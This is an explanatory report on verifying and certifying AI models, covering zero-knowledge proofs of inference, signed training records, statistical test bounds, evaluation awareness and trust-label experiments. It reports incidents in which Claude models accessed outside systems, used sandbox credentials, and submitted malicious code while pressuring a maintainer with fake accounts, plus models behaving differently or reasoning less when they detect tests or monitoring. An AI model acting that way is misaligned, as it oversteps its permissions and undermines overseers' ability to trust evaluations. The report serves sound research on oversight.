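A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The maker of A-4 could use one to prove, without revealing the model's weights, that it correctly answers at least 92% of 1,000 public multiple-choice questions about privacy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant terms.

- The statement is the public part. Here it consists of the questions, the correct answers, the 92% threshold and a commitment to A-4.
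- The witness is the private evidence for the statement. Here it consists of A-4's weights and a random number used to make the commitment.
- The relation is the rule that decides whether a witness supports a statement.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the model inside, and its maker cannot later open it to show a different model. A plain hash also prevents such a swap, but it doesn't fully hide the model, because anyone who suspected that A-4 was a copy of a public model could hash the public model and compare the two hashes. Hashing the model together with a random number prevents this.

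Write *h* for the model, *r* for the random number and *C* for the published commitment. Each question *xᵢ* has a correct answer *yᵢ*. The relation holds if both of these conditions are true:

- *C* = Commit(*h*, *r*)
- the number of questions for which *h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ* is at most 80

The first condition ties the score to one model, and the second is the test itself. A proof system for this relation must have three properties. Completeness means that a maker whose claim is true can always convince the checker. Knowledge soundness means that a maker who convinces the checker has weights that satisfy the relation, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

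To produce the proof, the maker runs A-4 on the questions and records every intermediate number in the calculation. The maker's software turns this record into a large set of equations that all hold only if each step followed the rules. The software then commits to the record and answers challenges about it at random points. It derives the challenges from a hash of the proof so far, so the maker can't choose convenient ones and doesn't need to exchange messages with the checker.

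Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the software encodes the claimed calculation and the rules as polynomials and compares them at a random point out of about 2¹²⁴, the comparison will almost certainly expose a false calculation, even if *d* is in the billions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of error in one such proof system at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, or about 1 in 10³¹.

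The marking scheme is part of the relation, so it must also be a calculation. Comparing letters is easy, but in CS-7 the software would have to decide whether a reply discloses an address. An exact search of the text is simple to prove but would miss an address that Marlin spelled out in words. If another AI model did the marking, the proof would have to cover that model's calculations as well.

### What a proof costs

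*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first practical demonstration of such evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting its maker. The paper's system proves each of a model's answers separately, then either bundles the proofs or makes one further proof that covers them all. It worked on models from simple regressions to medium-sized transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

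In April 2026, Bicakci still considered these proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, two systems showed that a single GPU was enough. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a joint project with university researchers, and Solberg released Sable later that month.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
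|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 135 MiB |
| Time to check one proof on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
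| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The figures for FlashProve's checking time and overhead come from *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

At these speeds, the maker of A-4 could prove its score on the 1,000 privacy questions with fairly little computing. If each question fits in one window and the answer is a single letter, generating the proofs for a model the size of Maverick would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and an ordinary processor would need nearly five hours to check them one by one. FlashProve suits this task because by default each proof covers one token, the model's most likely next one.

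Marlin's conversations require more checking, because CS-7 depends on the whole reply. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, which is how chatbots usually choose among likely words. Sable covers all the tokens, the sampling and where the reply stops. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for 5,000 attempts of that length would cost $320, take more than five days on one GPU and need about 660 GiB of storage.

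Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model, and by Solberg's estimate about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A single run of CS-7 would use about a quarter of that number. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. A busy service would eventually have to publish a new commitment, and Halden's certificate would need to be updated to match. Otherwise, customers could no longer connect the mark to the model.

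*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that withstands many kinds of cheating, though its guarantees are weaker than those of a zero-knowledge proof. On a single pass of the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, it was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof of the time.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

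FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers, so they don't prove anything about the exact calculation that a commercial service normally runs. Services use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on the software and on how many requests run together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers each time, but a proof needs a calculation with one right answer at every step.

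The substitute usually behaves like the original. According to Solberg, FlashProve changes the most likely next token at about 7% of positions in one set of texts and 9% in another, and Sable changes it at about 14% with Qwen2.5-32B. Benchmark scores change less. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU. A safety test that measures rare failures could be affected more, since one different word early in a reply may lead to a different reply.

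Solberg proposes that the company serve the whole-number version to its customers, so that the mark and the product match. In Solberg's tests, this version generated text as fast as the same model in a common compressed format when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the compressed model's speed. The whole-number version is also somewhat less accurate.

Song prefers to leave the service unchanged and allow some tolerance when checking it. In FlashProve-Next, the provider records its ordinary calculations while the model runs and then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within rounding error. If a share *s* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With half the work wrong and 105 samples, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider secretly retried 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of passing would be only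 about 1 in 2⁴¹.

By default, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. Song chose this threshold to catch providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model, which makes all the work wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the computation required rises roughly in proportion. Even then, the check could miss a change of a few words, which may be enough to turn a safe reply into a harmful one.

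A full proof shows an outsider that the maker has weights matching the commitment and that the whole-number version of this model got this score on these questions. It doesn't show that the questions measure privacy or that the answer key is right. It also doesn't show that Marlin is running the same model today, unless each of Marlin's answers comes with its own proof. Outsiders don't have to trust a chip vendor or the maker of A-4, but they do rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the software having no serious bugs. The FlashProve team had a computer check its proofs that the protocol is secure, but it only tested the programs that carry out the protocol, which gives weaker assurance.

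### Signed records of training

A hash identifies A-4 but gives no information about where it came from. Publishing the training code and data wouldn't prove its origin either, because training twice on the same data can produce different weights. So even someone who could afford to repeat the training couldn't check the maker's account that way.

Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a system called AICert that records training as it happens. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, developed it with the security company Mithril Security. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, and works in four steps:

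1. As the machine starts, the TPM stores hashes of the firmware, the software that starts the operating system, and critical system files. Any alteration changes these values.
2. AICert hashes the inputs to the training run, which are the code, the settings and the data.
3. The machine trains the model, and AICert hashes the finished weights.
4. The TPM signs a certificate that ties the inputs, the software and the weights together.

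Aguirre and Millet call the result an AI bill of materials, after the parts lists that manufacturers keep. Someone with a copy of the data can hash it and compare the hash with the one in the certificate. The certificate can also record how much computing power the run used, which matters where a law requires developers to report it.

The certificate proves that this software produced these weights from these inputs. If someone planted harmful examples in the data before training, the certificate would still correctly record the hash of the poisoned data. It therefore can't establish that training introduced no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Aguirre and Millet suggest that it could, but they acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned data or models.

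The prototype covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A backdoor in the original model could survive without appearing in the record. AICert also worked only with publicly available data and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. Anyone relying on the record had to trust the TPM, and therefore Microsoft, because Azure's TPM is virtual. For data about people, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own entry, so that a developer couldn't invent or alter entries unnoticed. They leave finding an efficient way to do this to future research.

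Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need to trust a cloud company. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. However, each proof covers a 512-token challenge, while training a large model involves trillions of tokens.

A training record is more useful with the other mechanisms, because they can all refer to the same weights. Denham could follow the hash of A-4 from the training record to a test result, and then to the model answering in Sorrel. If any of the hashes differed, Denham would know that the records described different models.

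### Fresh questions

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues found that many cryptographic schemes for certifying models rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. The main defence is to have the developer commit to the model first, then have the auditor draw new test questions at random, and only then have the developer prove the score. The model is final before the questions exist, so it can't depend on them.

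This order also lets the auditor draw a conclusion about questions outside the test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and passes any model whose error rate on *n* fresh questions is at most *t* + *d*, where *d* is a margin for chance. The probability that a model that meets the requirement fails is then at most 2e^(−2*nd*²), and so is the probability that a model with a true error rate above *t* + 2*d* passes.

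With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, both probabilities are below 0.1%. If the target for A-4 is an error rate of 8%, a model that gets more than 12% wrong would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. At FlashProve's speed, 10,000 one-letter answers would take about 26 hours to prove on one GPU and 40,000 would take more than four days.

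This formula is far too loose for rare failures. CS-7 allows Marlin one leak in 1,000 attempts, so a margin of 2 percentage points would be useless. An exact calculation is much more precise. With 5,000 fresh attempts and a limit of 5 leaks, a system that leaks once in 300 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor should choose the formula to suit the property.

The questions must also resemble the situations in which the model will be used. The guarantee applies to new questions from the same source, so it would not cover a kind of trick missing from the auditor's collection. Someone has to keep writing new questions, because a developer that has proved its score has seen the old ones. Luck and colleagues doubt that any audit based on public or reused test data can be secure if the developer has learned much of that data.

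An enclave can hide the test questions from the developer, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, in which the developer must know them to do the calculation. In Attestable Audits, only the enclave has access to the auditor's data, so an auditor could use a secret test more than once, provided that the published results revealed little about it. The prototype did not make use of this secrecy, since all three of its benchmarks are public.

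### Guarding the machine

Attackers with physical access have breached isolated hardware. This is a serious problem for an attested safety test, because the developer gains the most from a false result and may also own the computer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the protection on Nvidia's H100 GPU does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. An auditor who accepts an attestation from such a chip therefore needs to know where the chip is and who can open the case.

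A test could take place in a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls, with guards and a record of visitors. Chip makers and cloud companies also fix weaknesses they learn about. Because an attestation identifies the enclave's software and firmware, a checker can reject versions with known faults. Anyone can also search public logs for older marks whose results came from a faulty version and ask for a new test.

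Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors. If a retailer accepts a result only when all the machines agree, a forger has to break every one. But each machine also holds a copy of the model and the test, so an attacker can steal both by breaking any one of them. A developer with valuable weights may therefore prefer a single well-guarded machine, or a zero-knowledge proof, which it can produce on its own computers because physical access to them doesn't help it forge a result.

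## Whether the tests behind a mark measure safety, and for how long

A proof or a well-guarded machine can establish which model got which score on CS-7, but a retailer who relies on that score can still be wrong about how well Marlin protects data. The test may have included too few attempts to reveal a rare leak, it may measure something other than data protection, or Marlin and the people who try to trick it may have changed since the test.

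### Too few attempts

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so for a system that passes them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

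| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Any failures raise the bound. If Marlin leaks in 5 of 5,000 attempts, the most CS-7 allows, the measured rate is 1 in 1,000 but the upper bound is about 1 in 475.

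Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose Halden's 5,000 scripts consist of 50 tricks, each in 100 wordings, and Marlin falls for either every wording of a trick or none. Halden has then run only 50 independent tests, and even if Marlin passes them all, it might still fall for nearly 6% of the tricks that callers use.

Rare, severe harms are the hardest to certify against. Suppose Marlin leaks an address once in 1,000 attempts, costing $100 each time, while another system causes a $1 billion disaster once in 10 million uses. The expected cost is 10 cents per attempt for Marlin and $100 per use for the other system. In 5,000 tests, Halden would expect five leaks from Marlin but would have only a 0.05% chance of seeing the disaster. Showing that the disaster is rarer than once in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean tests. Halden couldn't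 risk a real disaster, so it would have to run them all in a simulation.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for such cases. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts (records of model runs). At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of containing no incidents. The search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

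The rate can be very different in another setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The incident caused no real-world harm. The two sets of evaluations used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a failure rate means little without the conditions of the test.

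Those conditions usually differ from ordinary use. In both cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's generally available products, so the results may overstate the danger to ordinary customers. Other differences make a test understate the danger, as when a scripted caller gives up after a few messages but a real one may come back every day for a month. Evaluators can also be wrong about their own set-up. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

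Halden could print the upper bound on the certificate, replacing "passed" with "fewer than 1 leak in 475 attempts, with 95% confidence". It could also concentrate its tests on difficult cases. If skilled attackers trigger a fault 100 times as often as ordinary callers, 3,000 clean attempts by attackers provide as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary ones, though the factor of 100 would itself be an estimate. For some properties, removing the opportunity to fail takes less work than testing for failures. If Marlin can open only the records of the customer who has logged in, Halden can check that permission directly instead of inferring safety from thousands of conversations.

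### Scores that reflect something else

More attempts don't help if the test measures the wrong property. Suppose A-5 gets 97% on the multiple-choice privacy test on which A-4 got 92%. A-5 may have scored higher because it reads more carefully and knows more law, neither of which shows that it keeps secrets. A certifier can check for this by comparing many models' scores on the safety test with their general ability. If general ability predicts the safety score almost perfectly, the test adds little information about safety, and a mark based on it will go to every capable model. A correlation doesn't make a test useless, though, because a more capable agent may really make fewer mistakes about which customer it is talking to.

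A test can also be too easy to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a limit without more hard tasks.

Even with a valid test score, a certifier needs a stated requirement to compare it with, though a company can manage its own risks by judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have reached it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgement usually leads to good decisions.

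Developers also tailor their systems to tests they know. Suppose Marlin leaks once in 500 attempts, whatever trick the caller uses. Corrie obtains the CS-7 scripts and trains Marlin on them until it leaks only once in 10,000 scripted attempts, which makes a pass almost certain. If 30% of real attempts use other tricks, and Marlin still leaks once in 500 of those, its overall rate is about 1 in 1,500. The test therefore shows a 20-fold improvement when the real one is about threefold. If callers notice which tricks have stopped working and all switch to the others, the rate returns to 1 in 500.

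Halden could detect this by keeping part of the test hidden. In 5,000 attempts with tricks that Corrie had never seen, Marlin would leak about ten times, compared with once or not at all on the public scripts. Outsiders would have to trust the choice of hidden questions, as they would with a secret test in an enclave.

Halden could also replace the scripts regularly, but then it could compare results from different years only if it also ran the new scripts on older products. *mkatavic's shortform*, a forum comment, suggests something similar for tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended. Evaluators would give each generation of models new tests and also run those tests on older models. The comment notes that a model with a better score may be better aligned or may be better at hiding its faults.

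### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does in use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines "evaluation invariance" as the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is under evaluation. Invariance matters more to a certifier than whether the model recognises the test, since a model that recognises it but behaves normally gives a fair result.

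Test results can be a less reliable guide to a model's real-world behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 five months earlier (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

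AISI found much the same when it tested a pre-release version. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether treating a situation as a test also affected the model's actions. In one audit, an AI judge concluded that this had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema, who reports these results, notes that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

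Models from Google and OpenAI also respond to signs of observation. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. This leaves an evaluator with less evidence, though writing less is not misbehaviour in itself.

Experts also disagree about how to interpret better behaviour in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI give different explanations for why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. One explanation is improved training, and the other is the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

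A certificate based on behaviour could lose most of its evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. In the worst case, a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and never fails in those runs. Only 120 of 3,000 clean runs then provide any evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. The published results for Mythos 5.2 don't show that it behaves like this, and a model might also suspect tests during ordinary work and behave just as well there. But a certifier who hasn't measured the effect can't rule out the worst case, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

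Bad behaviour during a test remains informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A certifier can therefore be more confident in refusing a mark after a failed test than in granting one after a pass.

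Certifiers can reduce the problem by giving a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, and publishing the difference in its behavior. They can also build tests from real tasks, with the customers' permission, and report how often the model identified them as tests. Where the harm would be severe, the certificate should depend partly on safeguards that work whether or not the model identifies a task as a test, such as limits on which systems it can access.

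### Changes to the product and its attackers

A valid verdict can become false soon after the certifier issues it. The entry in a certificate's object field reveals only some of the reasons.

| What changes | Example | Can a reader tell from the certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Corrie replaces A-4 with A-5 | Yes, if it names the model |
| Fine-tuning | Corrie trains A-4 further on a year of chats | Only if it identifies the exact weights, for example by a hash |
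| Safeguards or tools | Corrie relaxes a filter or lets Marlin send email | Only if it lists them |
| Attackers | A new trick spreads among fraudsters | No |

New versions arrive quickly. METR published evaluations of Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, so a one-year certificate for the first would have had more than half its term left when the third appeared. This pace also limits each evaluation. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and ran a small number of tests, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, the observations METR reported were from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concerned an early snapshot.

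A version number may not be precise enough either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A certificate for Fable's resistance to misuse would be wrong for Mythos, even though a hash of the weights would match both. A certificate therefore has to specify the safeguards and tools as well as the model.

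No form of version binding can detect when attackers improve. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes AISI's search for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The 3/*n* bound offers little protection here because it applies to attempts drawn at random, and attackers search for attempts that work. Once an attacker finds and shares one, a failure that was rare in the laboratory may become common.

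### The argument of "Certifying Ghosts"

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI is making certificates become outdated in this way even for products that contain no AI. The paper concerns the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as internet cameras and robots. Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, fix flaws during a support period and report those that attackers are actively exploiting, but the law doesn't require flawless software. The product goes through a conformity assessment once, and again only after a substantial modification.

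According to Mayoral-Vilches, this approach depends on four premises:

- finding flaws takes slow, skilled human work
- a product's exploitable flaws are knowable on the day it goes on sale
- attacks are rare enough to notice
- manufacturers can fix flaws before attackers use them

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents that find and exploit flaws weaken the first and make the other three false. A manufacturer could then follow every rule and still hold a certificate that no longer reflects the product's security.

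There is good evidence against the premise that finding flaws is slow human work. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 previously unknown real ones in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. Success rates on some tests with real flaws were only 13% to 20%, but those tests also date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes stronger cyber capabilities than any model the company had released before. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the CRA can still work when very many flaws are discovered, because a manufacturer may comply by fixing the most dangerous ones first and documenting its reasons.

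For roughly $100 per attempt, an AI agent may now find a flaw that nobody knew about at the assessment a week earlier. The manufacturer's declaration remains literally true, because it only has to cover known flaws, but it gives buyers much less assurance. This is a sound objection to relying on a single assessment, though researchers were finding flaws in certified products long before AI agents existed. The CRA partly addresses it by requiring manufacturers to update their risk assessments and fix flaws throughout the support period.

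The claim that attacks will become too common to notice has the weakest support. The CRA's reporting duty requires reliable evidence of successful exploitation, not just constant automated probing. Data in the paper's own appendix also weigh against the claim, since the share of known flaws that attackers exploit is small and has fallen from about 1.5% to under 1%.

On the speed of repairs, Mayoral-Vilches finds that across 3,549 flaws, the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most of the decline came before capable AI agents, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges. A check against the EU's database adds little, because 99.8% of its entries also appear in an American catalogue of exploited flaws. Recent medians are also biased downwards, because the data end in July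 2026 and so omit, for example, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers will first exploit in 2028. But this bias is unlikely to explain a fall from two years to five days, so the premise looks doubtful whatever the cause.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a safety signal which no longer matches reality is worse than none. Whether this is true depends on how buyers interpret the signal. Suppose attackers break into 2% of certified cameras and 20% of uncertified ones each year, and better tools raise these figures to 10% and 60%. Buyers can still use the mark to choose the safer camera. But a buyer who thinks the mark means a 2% risk underestimates the risk by a factor of five, and may connect the camera to something that needs better protection.

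The paper proposes continuous conformity, in which an AI agent keeps attacking and repairing the product, and the certificate attests to this ongoing defence. In trials, such a defence cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defence, so the results need independent confirmation. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could target the defending agent.

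### Expiry, reassessment and withdrawal

An expiry date limits how long a false certificate can circulate. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that some change makes Marlin's verdict false. The chance that the verdict still holds is 86% after three months and 54% after a year. Quarterly certificates would require four assessments a year, which a small developer may not be able to afford. Halden could instead certify resistance to tricks for a short term and database permissions, which change less often, for a longer one.

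Certifiers can also reopen an assessment in response to a specific event. Under both the CRA and the AI Act's rules for CE marking, the usual trigger is a substantial modification of the product, so a new method of attack doesn't count. Mayoral-Vilches proposes adding major changes in the threat environment as a trigger and judging products against a regularly updated account of what attackers can do. Halden could collect the tricks currently in use, run them on every certified agent each month, and reassess any agent that leaked more than CS-7 allows.

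Incidents can also trigger a reassessment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic made this revision at its own discretion, whereas a certificate that listed its triggers in advance would not depend on the developer's willingness to reconsider.

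Many triggers depend on monitoring the product in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should centre on gradual release, live data from deployed systems, incident handling and repeated authorisation, though tests before release are still necessary. Monitoring can also supply far more evidence than laboratory tests. If 1,000 retailers use Marlin and each sees 50 attempts a year to obtain another customer's address, that gives 50,000 real attempts a year, ten times as many as CS-7. With no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.006%.

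That figure assumes that monitors would catch every leak. If they would catch only half, the bound doubles. Nobody knows the true share well for AI agents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Monitoring also detects harm only once it has begun. Corrie can stop Marlin after two leaked addresses, but by the time monitors detect a disaster that happens once in 10 million uses, it may be too late to correct it.

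If Halden decides that Marlin no longer meets the requirement, retailers and shoppers need to know. Halden's public register could show whether each certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn, with the date and the reason. The reason matters because other products may share the fault. If the cause lies in A-4, Denham needs to check Sorrel too. A software agent can look up the status before every transaction, but a seal copied into a chat window stays there until Corrie removes it. Halden could instead host the seal's image and replace it with a notice on the day of withdrawal. Halden would need to reproduce a reported fault before acting, because a rival could otherwise get Marlin suspended with a false report.

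## How people respond to marks: the experiments

Even an accurate, up-to-date mark helps only the people who act on it. Researchers who study AI labels measure up to three outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire. Use is whether they adopt it, follow its advice or give it their money, although most studies only ask whether they intend to. Calibrated trust means that people rely more on safer systems and less on unsafe ones. If a mark makes everyone trust and use every system more, calibration doesn't improve.

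The experiments so far provide good evidence about trust, weaker evidence about use and almost none about calibration.

### Labels that raise trust

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with certification labels. In the first, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system, MyJob, to choose whom to interview. Half also saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use such systems by 1.10.

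The second experiment, with 232 people, used the same scenario and added a longer label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The original label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first experiment, and the longer one raised it by 2.63. Such a large change between two similar samples suggests that neither estimate of the original label's effect is reliable.

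The third experiment, the most informative, had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two invented systems. One group saw a label on system A, and the other saw no labels. Some participants rated systems that handled job and university applications, and others rated systems that recommended music and television series.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | System A | System B (uncertified for everyone) |
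|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence, group that saw a label on A | 5.06 | 3.92 |
| Trust in competence, group that saw no label | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use, group that saw a label on A | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Intention to use, group that saw no label | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label raised people's trust in system A's competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary) and their intention to use the system by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was similar for job applications and music.

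The label on A also lowered ratings of system B by about 0.3 points. Certified sellers may therefore gain partly at the expense of uncertified ones, whether or not the uncertified products are worse. However, the researchers told participants that system B had not received a certification label, and few real products carry such a notice.

When nobody draws attention to a missing label, people seem to assume that a product is average. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked 100 people in Germany and Austria to rate invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had none. Trust and intention to use rose with the level on the label, and participants would pay more for the higher-rated of two products. They rated unlabelled products about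 the same as those with the intermediate label.

A developer who expected a red light would therefore do better without a label, which is one reason Pfeuffer wants labels with several levels to be compulsory. The odds that the labels affected trust are about 10²³¹ to 1, but these odds don't measure the size of the effect. Each participant also rated 16 products in a row with little other information, so the labels were hard to ignore.

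An earlier Swiss study used a real label, the Digital Trust Label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Participants chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had received it.

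Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium (0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations). The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

The same study found signs that people liked the label more than they understood it. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. The researchers also interviewed 12 people, and only two understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four categories, as its designers intended. Some interviewees worried that a label without any measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

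### Labels that leave trust unchanged

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of trust seals for AI. The seals generally had no effect on trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although they understood the seals for it least.

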